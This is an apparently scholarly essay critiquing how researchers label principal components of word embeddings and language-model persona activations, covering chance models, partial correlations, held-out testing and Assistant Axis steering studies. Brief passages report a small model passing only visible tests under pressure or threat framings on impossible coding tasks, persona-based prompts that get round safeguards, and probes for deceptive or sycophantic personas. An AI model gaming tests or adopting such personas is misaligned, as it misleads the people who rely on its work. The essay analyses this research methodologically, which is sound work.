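Hollis and Westbury applied a Bonferroni correction to their 2,400 tests. This correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, so each correlation needed a p-value below about .00002. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at about 5%.

Even a weak correlation can pass that threshold because the sample is large. If there is no real relation, correlations across 12,344 words vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√12,344, or .009. A p-value of .00002 corresponds to about 4.3 of these standard deviations, so a correlation of about .04 is enough to pass.

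The table shows what correlations of different sizes mean in practice. The last column gives the chance that, of two random words, the one with the higher score also has the higher rating, assuming normal distributions.

| Correlation | Shared variance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| .04 | 0.2% | 51% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% |
| .42 | 18% | 64% |
| .64 | 41% | 72% |
| .90 | 81% | 86% |

The correlation between word2vec's first component and word frequency is .42, with a 95% confidence interval of about .41 to .43. It is clearly not zero, but the two share only about 18% of their variance. In a sample of only 50 words, by contrast, even a correlation of .27 would not be significant at the usual .05 level.

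In a large sample, many random directions will also pass the test. If one component has 3% of the variance and correlates with concreteness at .64, a random direction will typically get a correlation of √.03 × .64, or .11, from this component alone. Nearly three in four random directions would then have a correlation above .04. This is probably why 79% of word2vec's raw coordinates correlated reliably with concreteness.

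Inconsistent ratings lower correlations too. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability estimates what it would be if the ratings were perfectly consistent. Warriner and colleagues report split-half reliabilities of .91 for valence, .77 for dominance and .69 for arousal. The correction raises the valence component's correlation from .50 to .52, and the strongest correlation with arousal from .27 to .33. Noise in the ratings therefore explains little of why these correlations are below 1.

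### What different shuffles test

A chance model is useful only if it removes the structure being tested and leaves the rest of the data unchanged, so different questions need different models.

| Chance model | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the values within each word's vector | Each word's mean value and vector length | Do the coordinates contain consistent information? |
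| Shuffle each coordinate's values across words | Each coordinate's distribution | Do the coordinates correlate more than chance allows? |
| Shuffle the ratings across words | The embedding and its components | Is this component related to this attribute? |
| Replace the component with random directions | The embedding and the ratings | Does the component fit better than an arbitrary axis? |

Hollis and Westbury shuffled the values within each vector, which keeps its mean and length the same. For example, (3, −1, 4) could become (4, 3, −1). Any relation between an attribute and the mean or length therefore remains after the shuffle.

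This seems to have happened. After the shuffle, four components still passed the test, all for concreteness, with absolute correlations between .037 and .047. We would expect only 0.05 passes by chance across all 2,400 tests. Perhaps abstract and concrete words differ slightly in their mean values, which would make every shuffled coordinate correlate slightly with concreteness. Or perhaps words at the extremes of concreteness have longer vectors, which would make chance correlations vary more than the formula assumes. Neither explanation could account for a correlation of .64, but correlations of about .04 deserve little trust even when they pass the test.

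The natural test for a single label is to shuffle the ratings across words. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, did the equivalent by shuffling the item names 10,000 times and recomputing each correlation. Forms such as *run* and *running* are not independent observations, so the p-values will be too small unless related words are shuffled as a group.

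Neither shuffle shows whether a component is better than other directions. Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2021), in *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors*, made that comparison for grammar and names. They trained a linear classifier to predict part of speech from word vectors, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common part of speech. They did the same for named entities, such as people and organisations. For each principal component, they found the closest match among 57 part-of-speech directions, 57 named-entity directions and 57 random ones.

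Part-of-speech directions were the closest match most often, and both kinds did better than random directions on the first 20 components. Comparing equal numbers of directions mattered because the best of 57 random directions will match a component fairly well by luck. But a classifier probably favours high-variance directions even when its labels are meaningless, so training the same classifiers on shuffled labels would be a stricter comparison than using random directions.

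### Separating valence from dominance

An attribute can correlate with a component merely because it is related to another attribute that the component measures. Word2vec's fifth component, PC5, correlates with valence at .50 and dominance at .36, and PC7 correlates with them at .33 and .38. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation of .717 between valence and dominance ratings, so a component that correlates with one will usually correlate with the other.

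A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict about each. For a component P, dominance D and valence V, the partial correlation between P and D is

[ r(P,D) − r(P,V) × r(V,D) ] / √( [1 − r(P,V)²] × [1 − r(V,D)²] )

If PC5 were related to dominance only through valence, we would expect PC5 and dominance to correlate at .50 × .717, or .36. Hollis and Westbury found about that correlation, so the numerator of the partial correlation is almost zero. For PC7, the same calculation gives .33 × .717, or .24, but the actual correlation with dominance is .38.

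| Component | Rating | Correlation | After removing the other rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC5 | Valence | .50 | .37 |
| PC5 | Dominance | .36 | .00 |
| PC7 | Valence | .33 | .09 |
| PC7 | Dominance | .38 | .22 |

The labels "valence" for PC5 and "dominance" for PC7 both look better than they did from the raw correlations. For PC5, adding dominance to valence explains no more of the variance. For PC7, adding dominance to valence raises the explained variance from 11% to 15%, while adding valence to dominance raises it by less than one point. But 85% of the variance in PC7 remains unexplained, so "dominance" may just be the best of the available names.

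The published table gives only the sizes of the correlations, so the calculation assumes that valence and dominance correlate with each component in the same direction. For PC5, opposite directions are impossible, because the two ratings would then explain 131% of the variance. For PC7, they would explain 89%, which is very unlikely. The words at PC7's low-dominance end, such as *hellish* and *horrific*, are also clearly unpleasant.

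Noise in a rating can keep the calculation from removing all of that rating's influence. Correcting all the correlations for the ratings' reliability strengthens the result for PC7, with the value for dominance rising from .22 to .28 and the value for valence falling from .09 to −.05.

All the correlations in the formula should come from the same ratings. In the newer norms that Dodds and colleagues used, valence and dominance have a correlation of only .49. Using that figure would leave dominance with .15 on PC5, but it would mix two different measures of dominance. The disagreement between the norms still matters because, if the earlier raters partly confused dominance with valence, removing valence also removes some real dominance. Most of those raters rated words on only one of the attributes, so the high correlation in the earlier norms can't come mainly from individuals giving the same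 answers for both.

### Circular evidence

An attribute is not fully external if someone invented it to fit the component. One example is Hollis and Westbury's measure of specificity, the product of age of acquisition and word length. It correlated more strongly with PC4 (.43) than either variable did alone.

An increase of this size needs no special explanation. If two variables correlate with a component at .36 and .35, as these did, and with each other at .4, their sum will correlate with the component at

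(.36 + .35) / √(2 + 2 × .4) = .42

The product probably behaves much like the sum, so it would have reached about .43 whether or not it measured specificity. PC4 also correlates at .26 with the time people take to start reading a word aloud, more strongly than any other component does. This isn't evidence for specificity either, since longer words tend to take longer. A better test would use a measure defined independently of PC4, such as the number of links between a noun and the most general category in WordNet.

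#### Seven emotional framings

Circularity is harder to notice when the attribute is itself a direction in the embedding. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks with impossible requirements. After the model's first attempt, a follow-up message used one of eight framings: calm, pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. Each framing had 20 conversations.

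For each framing, Usman averaged the model's final-layer activations at the last token of its responses, subtracted the average for the calm framing, and scaled the results to equal length. The first principal component of these seven vectors explained 59.5% of the variance. To interpret it, Usman built a reference axis by subtracting the average of the two positive framings (curiosity and encouragement) from the average of three negative ones (pressure, threat and shame). The cosine between this axis and the component was .951.

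The cosine of .951 is weaker support for a positive–negative label than it appears, because five of the seven vectors that produced the component also produced the reference axis. Most of the differences among the seven vectors lie along the first component, so almost any axis made by subtracting some of them from others will point partly the same way. A random split into three framings against two would typically have a cosine of around .65, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

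There are 210 ways to choose three framings for one side and two for the other. Computing the cosine for all of them would show how unusual .951 is. Usman says the labels were made by hand after the fact and correctly calls the result descriptive rather than confirmatory.

A real test would need new framings that were not used in the PCA, and ratings of their tone from people who had not seen the results. It would also need more than seven framings, because a correlation across seven points must reach about .75 to be significant at the .05 level.

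### Held-out items

Any step that uses the ratings can fit chance patterns in them. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) give an extreme example in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*. They searched GloVe vectors for directions that matched human ratings of properties such as the size of animals or the cost of clothing, and every direction fitted the ratings perfectly. When they assigned the ratings to the wrong words and searched again, every direction still fitted perfectly.

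This happens because a direction in this space has 300 numbers to adjust, while most categories had only about 50 items. On items left out of the fitting, directions based on the real ratings put only 54% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

PCA doesn't use ratings, so their correlation with a component chosen in advance isn't inflated, but searching for the component that correlates best does inflate it. Among 300 components unrelated to an attribute, the highest correlation will be about .03 with ratings for 12,344 words, but about .4 with ratings for 50. Someone with a small set of ratings can therefore almost always find a component that seems to match.

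The remedy is to split the rated words into two sets before comparing their ratings with any component. The first set can be used freely to choose a component, decide which end is positive, choose a label and combine attributes. The second set is reserved for one final calculation. The PCA can include all the words because it doesn't use their ratings. Related forms of a word should again stay in the same set, or the second set will contain near copies of words in the first.

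With enough data, a model explains almost as much variance in new words as in the words used to fit it. When Hollis and Westbury predicted American lexical decision times from 70 components, their model explained 30.5% of the variance in the half of the words used to fit it and 28.8% in the other half. They had roughly 90 words for every component. Westbury's model of how alive things are, which failed completely on new words, used only 598 words and selected its components from a much larger set.

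### Attributes missing from the list

The listed attribute that best matches a component may be a stand-in for something that nobody measured. If a component measured an unlisted attribute perfectly, and that attribute correlated with word frequency at .42, the component would also correlate with frequency at .42. Frequency could then correlate more strongly with the component than any other variable on the list without being what the component measures.

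Formality is a plausible interpretation of word2vec's first component, which has *implement* and *evaluate* at one end and *wienie* and *fatso* at the other. Erk and Apidianaki used human formality ratings for 1,274 words and found that word frequency alone put 63% of pairs in the right order, presumably because formal words tend to be rarer. On the first component, however, the words at the formal end are more frequent. Formality alone would produce the opposite correlation with frequency, so it can't be the whole explanation.

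A missing attribute can also make a listed one look weaker than it is. PC1 correlates at .42 with frequency. Suppose it also correlated at .40 with formality, and that frequency and formality correlated with each other at −.40. The partial correlation between PC1 and formality, controlling for frequency, would then be .68. Together the two attributes would explain 56% of the variance in PC1, compared with 18% for frequency alone.

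The emotional framings are also missing an attribute, because the messages differed in what they asked for as well as in tone. The curiosity message asked why the task was impossible, and the encouragement message praised honesty. The pressure message allowed a shortcut, and the threat message mentioned that only the visible tests counted. None of the 20 answers under curiosity passed all the visible tests, compared with eight under pressure and nine under threat. The first component might therefore separate explanations from attempts at working code. Testing friendly requests for a shortcut and stern requests for an explanation would show whether the component tracks this difference or emotional tone.

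Nobody can list every possible attribute, but a label's errors often suggest which ones are missing. Researchers can predict each word's score from all the measured attributes, then read the words whose actual scores are furthest from the prediction. If the words that score much higher than predicted share a property, that property is a candidate for the next round of ratings, which should use different words.

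### Starting from a named attribute

We can also choose a name first and then build a direction for it. Grand and colleagues call their version semantic projection. To build a scale for size, they subtracted each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and averaged the nine differences. An animal's position on the scale is the dot product of its vector with this average.

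Subtracting one from the other is essential because *big* and *small* are both frequent adjectives that people use about the same things, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation with human ratings was .06, compared with .47 when they used both ends.

Semantic projection can place the same words differently on different scales. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, with 25 people rating the items in each. Correlations between the projections and the ratings ranged from −.15 for cities by cost to .94 for first names by gender, and 32 of the 52 combinations were statistically significant. The method also worked in word2vec, but the median correlation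 was lower, at .33.

The correlations persist without the most obvious items, such as whales and mice. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful tests, the median correlation fell from .61 to .47, and people's agreement about the remaining items fell as well. The same check is useful for principal components, because the correlation would fall much further if a label fit only the ends of a component.

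Starting from a name avoids two of the problems with reading components. The researcher fixes the label before seeing any scores, and the direction can combine information from many components. The results still depend on which antonyms the researcher chooses. The nine differences for a feature often pointed in different directions: the cosine between one difference and the average of the others was .53 on average.

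#### Adding human ratings

A low correlation may mean that the antonyms were badly chosen rather than that the embedding lacks the information. Erk and Apidianaki tried to correct poor antonym directions with ratings. Their method fits a direction to the ratings of some words while keeping it close to the direction from the antonyms. It also treats the antonyms as items with extreme ratings. On the data that Grand and colleagues collected, antonyms alone ordered 64% of pairs correctly, while the combined method ordered 80% correctly.

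The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Each test typically trained on 40 items and held out ten, but the score also counted pairs of one held-out item and one training item, which made up about 90% of the total. A method that reproduced the training ratings exactly and gave every held-out item the average rating would order about 75% of these mixed pairs correctly, despite having no information about the held-out items, because a training item with a high rating does rank above most others. This does not raise the antonym method's score.

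This could also explain why the combined method gained most, 27 percentage points on average, on the 20% of combinations where antonyms did worst. The prediction errors are more informative. Always predicting the average rating would give a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's typical error was better than that with GloVe, at 0.7, but worse with BERT, at 2.0, even though the method appeared to order 71% of pairs correctly with BERT. Counting only pairs of held-out items would have avoided the problem.

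#### Reducing many named axes to a few

One can combine the two approaches by building many named axes and then applying PCA to the words' positions on them. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with 28 axes and found three components that explained 40% to 55% of the variance. If the axes had been unrelated, each component would have explained 3.6%, and three would have explained about 11%.

The strongest evidence that this structure resembles people's judgements comes from the relations between the axes. For each pair of axes in one Gemma model, Kozlowski and colleagues compared the correlation between words' positions with the correlation between people's ratings. Across all pairs, the correlation between these two sets of values was .82. They also compared the human values with the cosines between the axes, which don't depend on the 301 words in the analysis, and found a correlation of .76.

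These relations also affected the models' answers. When the researchers moved a word's vector along one axis, such as *beautiful–ugly*, the models changed their answers about other axes, such as *kind–cruel*. The size of the change depended on the cosine between the two axes.

The names of the three components are less certain. The first clearly separated good from bad and the third roughly matched activity, but the second did not match potency. The second component had *plain* and *slow* at one end and *spicy* and *fiery* at the other, and Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy".

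The amount of variance in each component also depends on which axes the researchers include. If 14 of the 28 axes correlated with one another at .4, the first component would have at least 22% of the variance, even if the theme they shared were minor in the embedding as a whole.

A set of named axes can't reveal an attribute unrelated to all of them, but a PCA of the full vectors can. For example, PC6 of word2vec has *mango* and *honey* at one end, so it may measure edibility. Comparing PC6 scores with edibility ratings could test this.

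People would rate how edible a few hundred randomly chosen things are, without seeing the PC6 scores. Half of the ratings would be used to fit an edibility direction, with the antonym method or a regression, and the other half to compare that direction with PC6. If PC6 predicted the held-out ratings nearly as well as the fitted direction did, "edibility" would be a good name for PC6. If the fitted direction did much better, the embedding would contain information about edibility, but PC6 would capture only a small part of that information.

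## Reading components of language-model activations and testing them by steering

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so each word is one item in a PCA. A large language model computes a new vector for every token at every layer, and each vector depends on the text before it. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as one item before applying PCA to these activations. They can average the activations over many responses that share a property, such as the character the model is playing, so that most other differences between the responses average out.

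Researchers can also change an activation's position along a component while the model is writing, which isn't possible with a table of word vectors. They then check whether the text changes as the component's name would lead them to expect. Lu and colleagues used both techniques, reading components and steering along them, to study the characters, or personas, that chat models adopt.

### From responses to role vectors

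Lu and colleagues studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to list 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and to write five instructions for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every instruction with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

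A language model then sorted the responses into three groups: those in which the tested model was fully in role, those in which it played the role but still called itself an AI, and those in which it did not play the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for the first two groups. They kept an average only if it came from at least ten responses, which left 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

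After mean subtraction, explaining 70% of the variance took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If all of Gemma's components had equal variance, it would take 314.

Role vectors averaged over fewer responses are noisier. If single responses vary 50 times as much as roles do, measured by variance, the noise variance in an average over 1,200 responses is about 4% of the variance between roles, but in an average over ten it is five times the variance between roles. A few role vectors with close to the minimum number of responses could therefore affect the components.

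Including both kinds of average may also have influenced the result. Each role could contribute at most two vectors, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen contributed both. The two versions differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI. Each PCA therefore included more than a hundred pairs contrasting a model that is partly its usual self with one that is not, which could have helped make this contrast the first component. Running the PCA on the fully in-role vectors alone would show how much including both kinds matters.

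### The first three components

The table shows three of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first three components in Qwen and Llama. The last column gives the correlation, across roles, between the two models' cosines with the component.

| Component | Qwen | Llama | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | *bohemian, wanderer, trickster* against *evaluator, examiner, reviewer* | *ghost, hermit, wraith* against *interpreter, tutor, evaluator* | above .92 |
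| PC2 | *swarm, hive, purist* against *procrastinator, amateur, teenager* | *avatar, swarm, hive* against *teenager, amateur, fool* | .89 |
| PC3 | *caregiver, counselor, empath* against *hacker, spy, saboteur* | *idealist, survivor, blogger* against *robot, mathematician, virus* | .56 |

Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 as running from role-playing to assistant-like. They call PC2 "collective" against "individual" in Qwen and Llama, and "informal" against "systematic" in Gemma. They suggest a different contrast for PC3 in each model, with a question mark after each one.

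The label for PC2 is doubtful even in Qwen and Llama. A *swarm* is clearly collective, but a *teenager* is no more individual than a *lawyer*. "Lofty" against "casual" fits both ends at least as well, and would also fit Gemma's PC2, which has *theorist* at one end and *amateur* at the other. However, one set of Gemma lists is probably mislabelled, because the lists in the main comparison are identical to those an appendix gives for Gemma's base model (the version before chat training), and the appendix gives different lists for the chat model.

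PC1 could also plausibly be labeled writing style, since an *evaluator* writes plain, explanatory prose and a *wraith* probably doesn't. Style is hard to rule out because the role vectors are averages over the words of the responses.

One of the study's checks fits the style label quite well. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's responses through Gemma's base model and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosines of .93, .87 and .83 with those of the chat model. They conclude that these dimensions probably exist before chat training. But the base model only processed the chat model's responses rather than generating its own in a role, so PC1 must partly describe the text a model is processing. PC1 could still represent the character behind the text, so this check does not distinguish character from style.

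### Agreement between models

Agreement between models is useful evidence because random quirks of one training run should not recur in another. Lu and colleagues compared how the components arranged the roles, because each model has its own activation space and the components' directions can't be compared across models. On PC1, every pair of models had a correlation above .92. Gemma's correlations with the other two models were below .61 on PC2 and close to zero on PC3.

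The high correlation for PC1 makes it unlikely that the component is noise. The correlation is weaker evidence about the label, since the roles could fall in the same order in all three models whether that order reflects character or style. All three models also received the same roles, instructions and questions, so any feature of the list that tends to produce a particular component would do so in every model.

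Low agreement between models on later components may mean that the models represent personas differently, or that they share a plane of variation but divide it into different axes, as happens when components have similar variances. Comparing the whole space spanned by the first three components between models would distinguish these explanations.

Two models can have similar components but different lists of extreme roles. Despite the correlation of more than .92, Qwen and Llama share none of their five most extreme roles at the role-playing end of PC1. At the assistant end, they share *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*.

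### The default assistant

Lu and colleagues checked their label for PC1 mainly by looking at the position of the default assistant, meaning the model answering the same questions without a role. They measured how far it was from the nearer end of each component's range, on a scale where 0 is the end and .5 is the middle. The distance was .03 on PC1 and between .27 and .50 on the next nine components.

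A random position within the range would be this close to the predicted end of PC1 only 3% of the time, so PC1 separates the default assistant from most of the roles. But the style label predicts the same result, because the default assistant also writes plain, explanatory prose.

Cases where persona and style don't match would be more informative, such as an assistant writing a dramatic monologue for a user or a *smuggler* answering in plain prose. If PC1 measures persona, the assistant should stay near the assistant end of PC1 and the smuggler should not be there.

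Lu and colleagues found some evidence on this using a closely related direction. They simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy and philosophical discussion of AI. Coding conversations stayed in the assistant range, while therapy and philosophy moved away from it in all three models. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved the activations away, which is probably why Gemma drifted on some writing tasks. A user can ask for rougher, more ironic prose without asking the model to become someone else, so style seems to account for at least part of the movement.

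### What steering adds

To steer a model, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of a direction v to the activation h at every token:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength and is scaled to the typical length of activations in that layer. If the text changes in the predicted way, something along v influences what the model writes.

They tested whether steering away from the assistant end makes models adopt other identities. They chose 50 roles close to that end, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, because unsteered models usually played these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Each role had four instructions, and each instruction was paired with five questions, such as "What is your name?", for a total of 1,000 combinations. A language model judged whether each response came from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

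All three models took on new identities more often when steered away from the assistant. Llama did so most readily, splitting evenly between human and nonhuman characters. Gemma mostly became nonhuman characters, and Qwen mostly human ones. In the role of a debugger, unsteered Qwen gave its name as Qwen. With steering, it became Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it was called C-17 and prayed to a god of code. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

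The label "away from the assistant" describes what all three models moved away from, but it doesn't predict what each became, which differed between models.

Lu and colleagues also found that steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful responses to prompts that use personas to get around a model's safeguards.

#### Why an effect doesn't settle the label

Steering along one direction also moves the activation along every direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Adding α times a unit vector v changes the activation's position along another unit vector w by α × cos(v, w). If a style direction had a cosine of .7 with a persona direction, steering by 10 units along the persona direction would also move the activation 7 units along the style direction. We therefore can't determine from a change in output which of the two labels is right. We would expect the mystical prose under strong steering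 if the direction partly encoded style.

A stricter test would also steer with random directions of the same length, since any large change to the activations can disturb a model. It would also score style and claimed identity separately. If steering changed style at low strengths and claimed identity only at higher ones, "assistant-likeness" would be a poor description of the direction's main effect.

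Even a correct label can be incomplete. The roles *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the assistant, but we would expect them to behave differently. *Many Are My Names* (2026) broke personas down into features learned by sparse autoencoders and found that a teacher character had features such as "teacher" and "friendly", while a child character had "young child". A single position between assistant and non-assistant leaves out these differences.

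The label may also depend on whose words the model is processing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, replayed a conversation in which Qwen gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. They kept its activations near the assistant end of the direction only while it was writing, and its activations on the user's messages followed almost the same path as without the intervention. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the direction represents the user during the user's turns. The experiment used one conversation and one model, but if the result holds more widely, a label based on the model's responses applies to only some of the tokens it processes.

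### PC1 and the Assistant Axis

The main steering tests used the Assistant Axis rather than PC1. Lu and colleagues computed this axis by subtracting the average of the fully in-role vectors from the average for the default assistant. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above .60 at every layer and above .71 at the middle layer.

A cosine similarity of .71 between the Assistant Axis and PC1 is far higher than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the angle between them is still about 45 degrees, so only about half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1. An effect of steering along the axis could come partly or wholly from the component perpendicular to PC1.

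Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with PC1 itself. The effects were similar, except that Qwen more often invented human experiences and less often became mystical. These results are much better evidence for the interpretation of PC1 than its cosine with the axis. But PC1 was less effective than the axis when they used it only to stop activations from drifting too far from the assistant.

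They recommend the contrast direction because PC1 need not have the same meaning in every model. They found that in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release of the same size as Llama 3.3 70B, the default assistant did not lie at one end of PC1, and steering with PC1 gave ambiguous results. The close agreement among the three main models therefore doesn't extend to Llama 3.1 70B, even though one of the three is also a Llama model.

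Others have used the name more loosely. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *assistant axis*, uses it for both the contrast direction and the leading component. The abstract of the January 2026 paper also called the leading component an "Assistant Axis", but the abstract that Lu and colleagues published for ICML later that year describes only an axis in activation space. The newer wording fits the Llama 3.1 result better.

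The contrast direction also affected models that had never had chat training. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. When the base models completed openings such as "My job is to", steering towards the assistant end made them describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. In these models, "helpful professional" would therefore be a better name for the direction than "AI assistant".

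#### A negative result from coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied similar drift in real coding sessions. They gave a model the history of a session, asked it a short unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and had another model rate from 0 to 3 how assistant-like the answer was. After the history of one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler text of the same length.

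When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis, the model's position on the axis recovered, but its score for tone and expressed preferences did not. So a model can return to the assistant's usual position without writing like the assistant again. This is one negative result, and a different layer or steering strength might have worked. The role-adoption test measured whether the model claims another identity, which this score does not measure.

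The two studies also seem to disagree about coding, which kept models close to the assistant in the simulated conversations. Those conversations had at most 15 turns and the coding session had 1,242, but length probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ding and colleagues found that drift appeared early and did not build up. They also found that the size of the drift depended heavily on the judge. Across all 57 of their sessions, the average drift from two of the judges was indistinguishable from zero.

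### Other lists of roles and traits

A language model helped choose the roles, and a different list could give different components. For example, a list of only professions probably wouldn't produce the same first component.

Lu and colleagues also tried a list of 240 traits instead of roles. To make each trait vector, they took the average activation when the model was told to show the trait and subtracted the average when it was told to avoid it. The first component had *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* at one end, and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other. They take this as support for the assistant label, since companies train assistants to be calm and methodical.

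This is useful support because the trait vectors don't include separate averages for fully and partly in-role responses, so that feature of the role list can't explain the result. But the component also fits a simpler label, self-control, and Lu and colleagues use a similar contrast ("regulated" against "reactive") to name it in Gemma and Qwen. The trait components also agreed better between models than the role components did, with correlations of at least .70 for each of the first three. The stability of the later components therefore seems to depend on the list as well as the models.

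A third list gave different leading components. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used 385 scales, such as *joyful–miserable*, from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. They had a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, respond to everyday situations as someone at each end of a scale would, then subtracted the average activation for one end from the average for the other. The two main components of these differences were social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

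These results don't directly contradict Lu and colleagues' trait analysis, because the model and how the vectors were made also differed. In Llama, for instance, their first trait component runs from *diplomatic* and *supportive* to *petty* and *bitter*, which is close to warmth. But with this third list, assistant-likeness is no longer the obvious name for the leading component.

The comparison with human ratings is the strongest part of the study by Geng and colleagues. For every pair of scales, they measured how similar the scales were in the model and how strongly people's ratings on them correlated. Across all pairs, these two measures correlated at .77.

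Some of this agreement comes from the prompts, which named the characters that people had rated highest or lowest on each scale. Two scales with the same characters at their ends would tend to get similar activations for that reason alone. Without the names, the correlation fell from .775 to .635 on the 220 scales that allowed a comparison. The lower figure is still strong agreement and is a better estimate of what the model contributes by itself.

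Researchers have also begun to reuse the method with narrower lists. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) runs PCA on deceptive, sycophantic and honest personas, and scores text by its position on the first component. This may be useful for detecting deception, but we would expect deception to account for much of the variance with such a list, so its rank among the components is weak evidence of its importance in the model as a whole.

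### How many dimensions

The number of components needed for 70% of the variance is only one measure of how many dimensions a space has. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

The participation ratio equals the number of components if all have the same variance, and 1 if a single component has all of it. Suppose one component has 40% of the variance and 60 others have 1% each. The participation ratio is 1/(.4² + 60 × .01²), or about 6, but it takes 31 components to reach 70% of the variance, so the same space could be described as having 6 dimensions or 31.

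The dimension count also changes with training. In a Qwen3 model, the study found that persona vectors had a lower participation ratio after fine-tuning on insecure code, especially near the final layer. A dimension count therefore describes one version of a model at one layer.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) estimated that personas in three smaller models span 15 to 23 dimensions, using two methods that don't depend on a 70% threshold. The space it analysed had roughly 300 dimensions, so personas seem to occupy a fairly small part of it, though one with more than four dimensions.

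The same study found that the space is curved, and that professional and fictional characters lie in regions that curve differently. Principal components are straight directions, so a single curved path can span several of them, as the path of calendar years does in word embeddings. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight direction captures everything about the assistant.

All the persona components together explain only about a fifth to a third of the variance in ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects things like subject matter and grammar, which the averaging had removed.

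### From persona space to minds

*Where is the Mind?* draws philosophical conclusions from this work. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entities associated with a language model, if any, should count as minds. One candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They argue that two other views deserve equally serious consideration. The first is that a change of persona within a conversation replaces one mind with another. The second is that all conversations in which a model has the same persona belong to the same mind.

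They base these views on three hypotheses:

- Single directions can change a model's character in almost every context.
- Such directions together form a persona space with few dimensions.
- The space contains distinct regions in which the model tends to settle, each corresponding to a coherent persona.

The PCA mainly bears on the second hypothesis. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence "promising but still limited", because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. They nevertheless conclude that the seemingly endless variety of characters is surface variation on a handful of dimensions.

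The results support a weaker claim. After centring, 448 points can span at most 447 dimensions, so comparing four components with the thousands of coordinates in Gemma's activations is misleading. Averaging over the same questions also removes many other differences. A better comparison would use a few hundred averages unrelated to personas, such as averages of responses about different subjects, each taken over the same number of responses. If those also needed only a few components, the small number would not be special to personas. The 30% of variance outside the four components may also include much of what makes each character distinctive.

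PCA can't test the third hypothesis, because it uses only variances and covariances. Suppose half the personas lie at −1 on some axis and the other half at +1. The variance is 1, the same as for a standard normal distribution, which has no gap in the middle. So PCA would return the same eigenvalue whether the personas formed two separate regions or a continuous range.

Beckmann and Butlin rely on other evidence for the regions. For example, they point out that different kinds of narrow harmful training push models towards similar "evil" personas, and that moving a model away from the assistant takes sustained pressure from a user. Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought Qwen back to the assistant range.

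But they also found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the Assistant Axis. They concluded that the position depends mostly on that message rather than on where the model was before. This is evidence against a region that holds the model strongly, since the model's previous position should then matter more. The test isn't decisive, because the user's message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

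A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that a persona can persist through the model's stored activations for its own replies. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to claim it was conscious and shifted those activations along the Assistant Axis, leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original activations and a language model all ten times with the shifted ones. On twelve further questions, the shift lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (the conscious persona).

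This is good causal evidence that past activations help maintain a persona, at least in this conversation. It doesn't show that the persona occupies a separate region, since the same edit would also work if the persona lay on a smooth scale.

As Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, the view that one mind spans many conversations depends most on personas occupying separate regions of activation space, because otherwise nothing marks where one persona ends and another begins. Researchers could test for such regions by recording activations across many varied conversations and looking for gaps between clusters. They could also push a model's activations slightly away from a cluster and see whether they return once the pushing stops.
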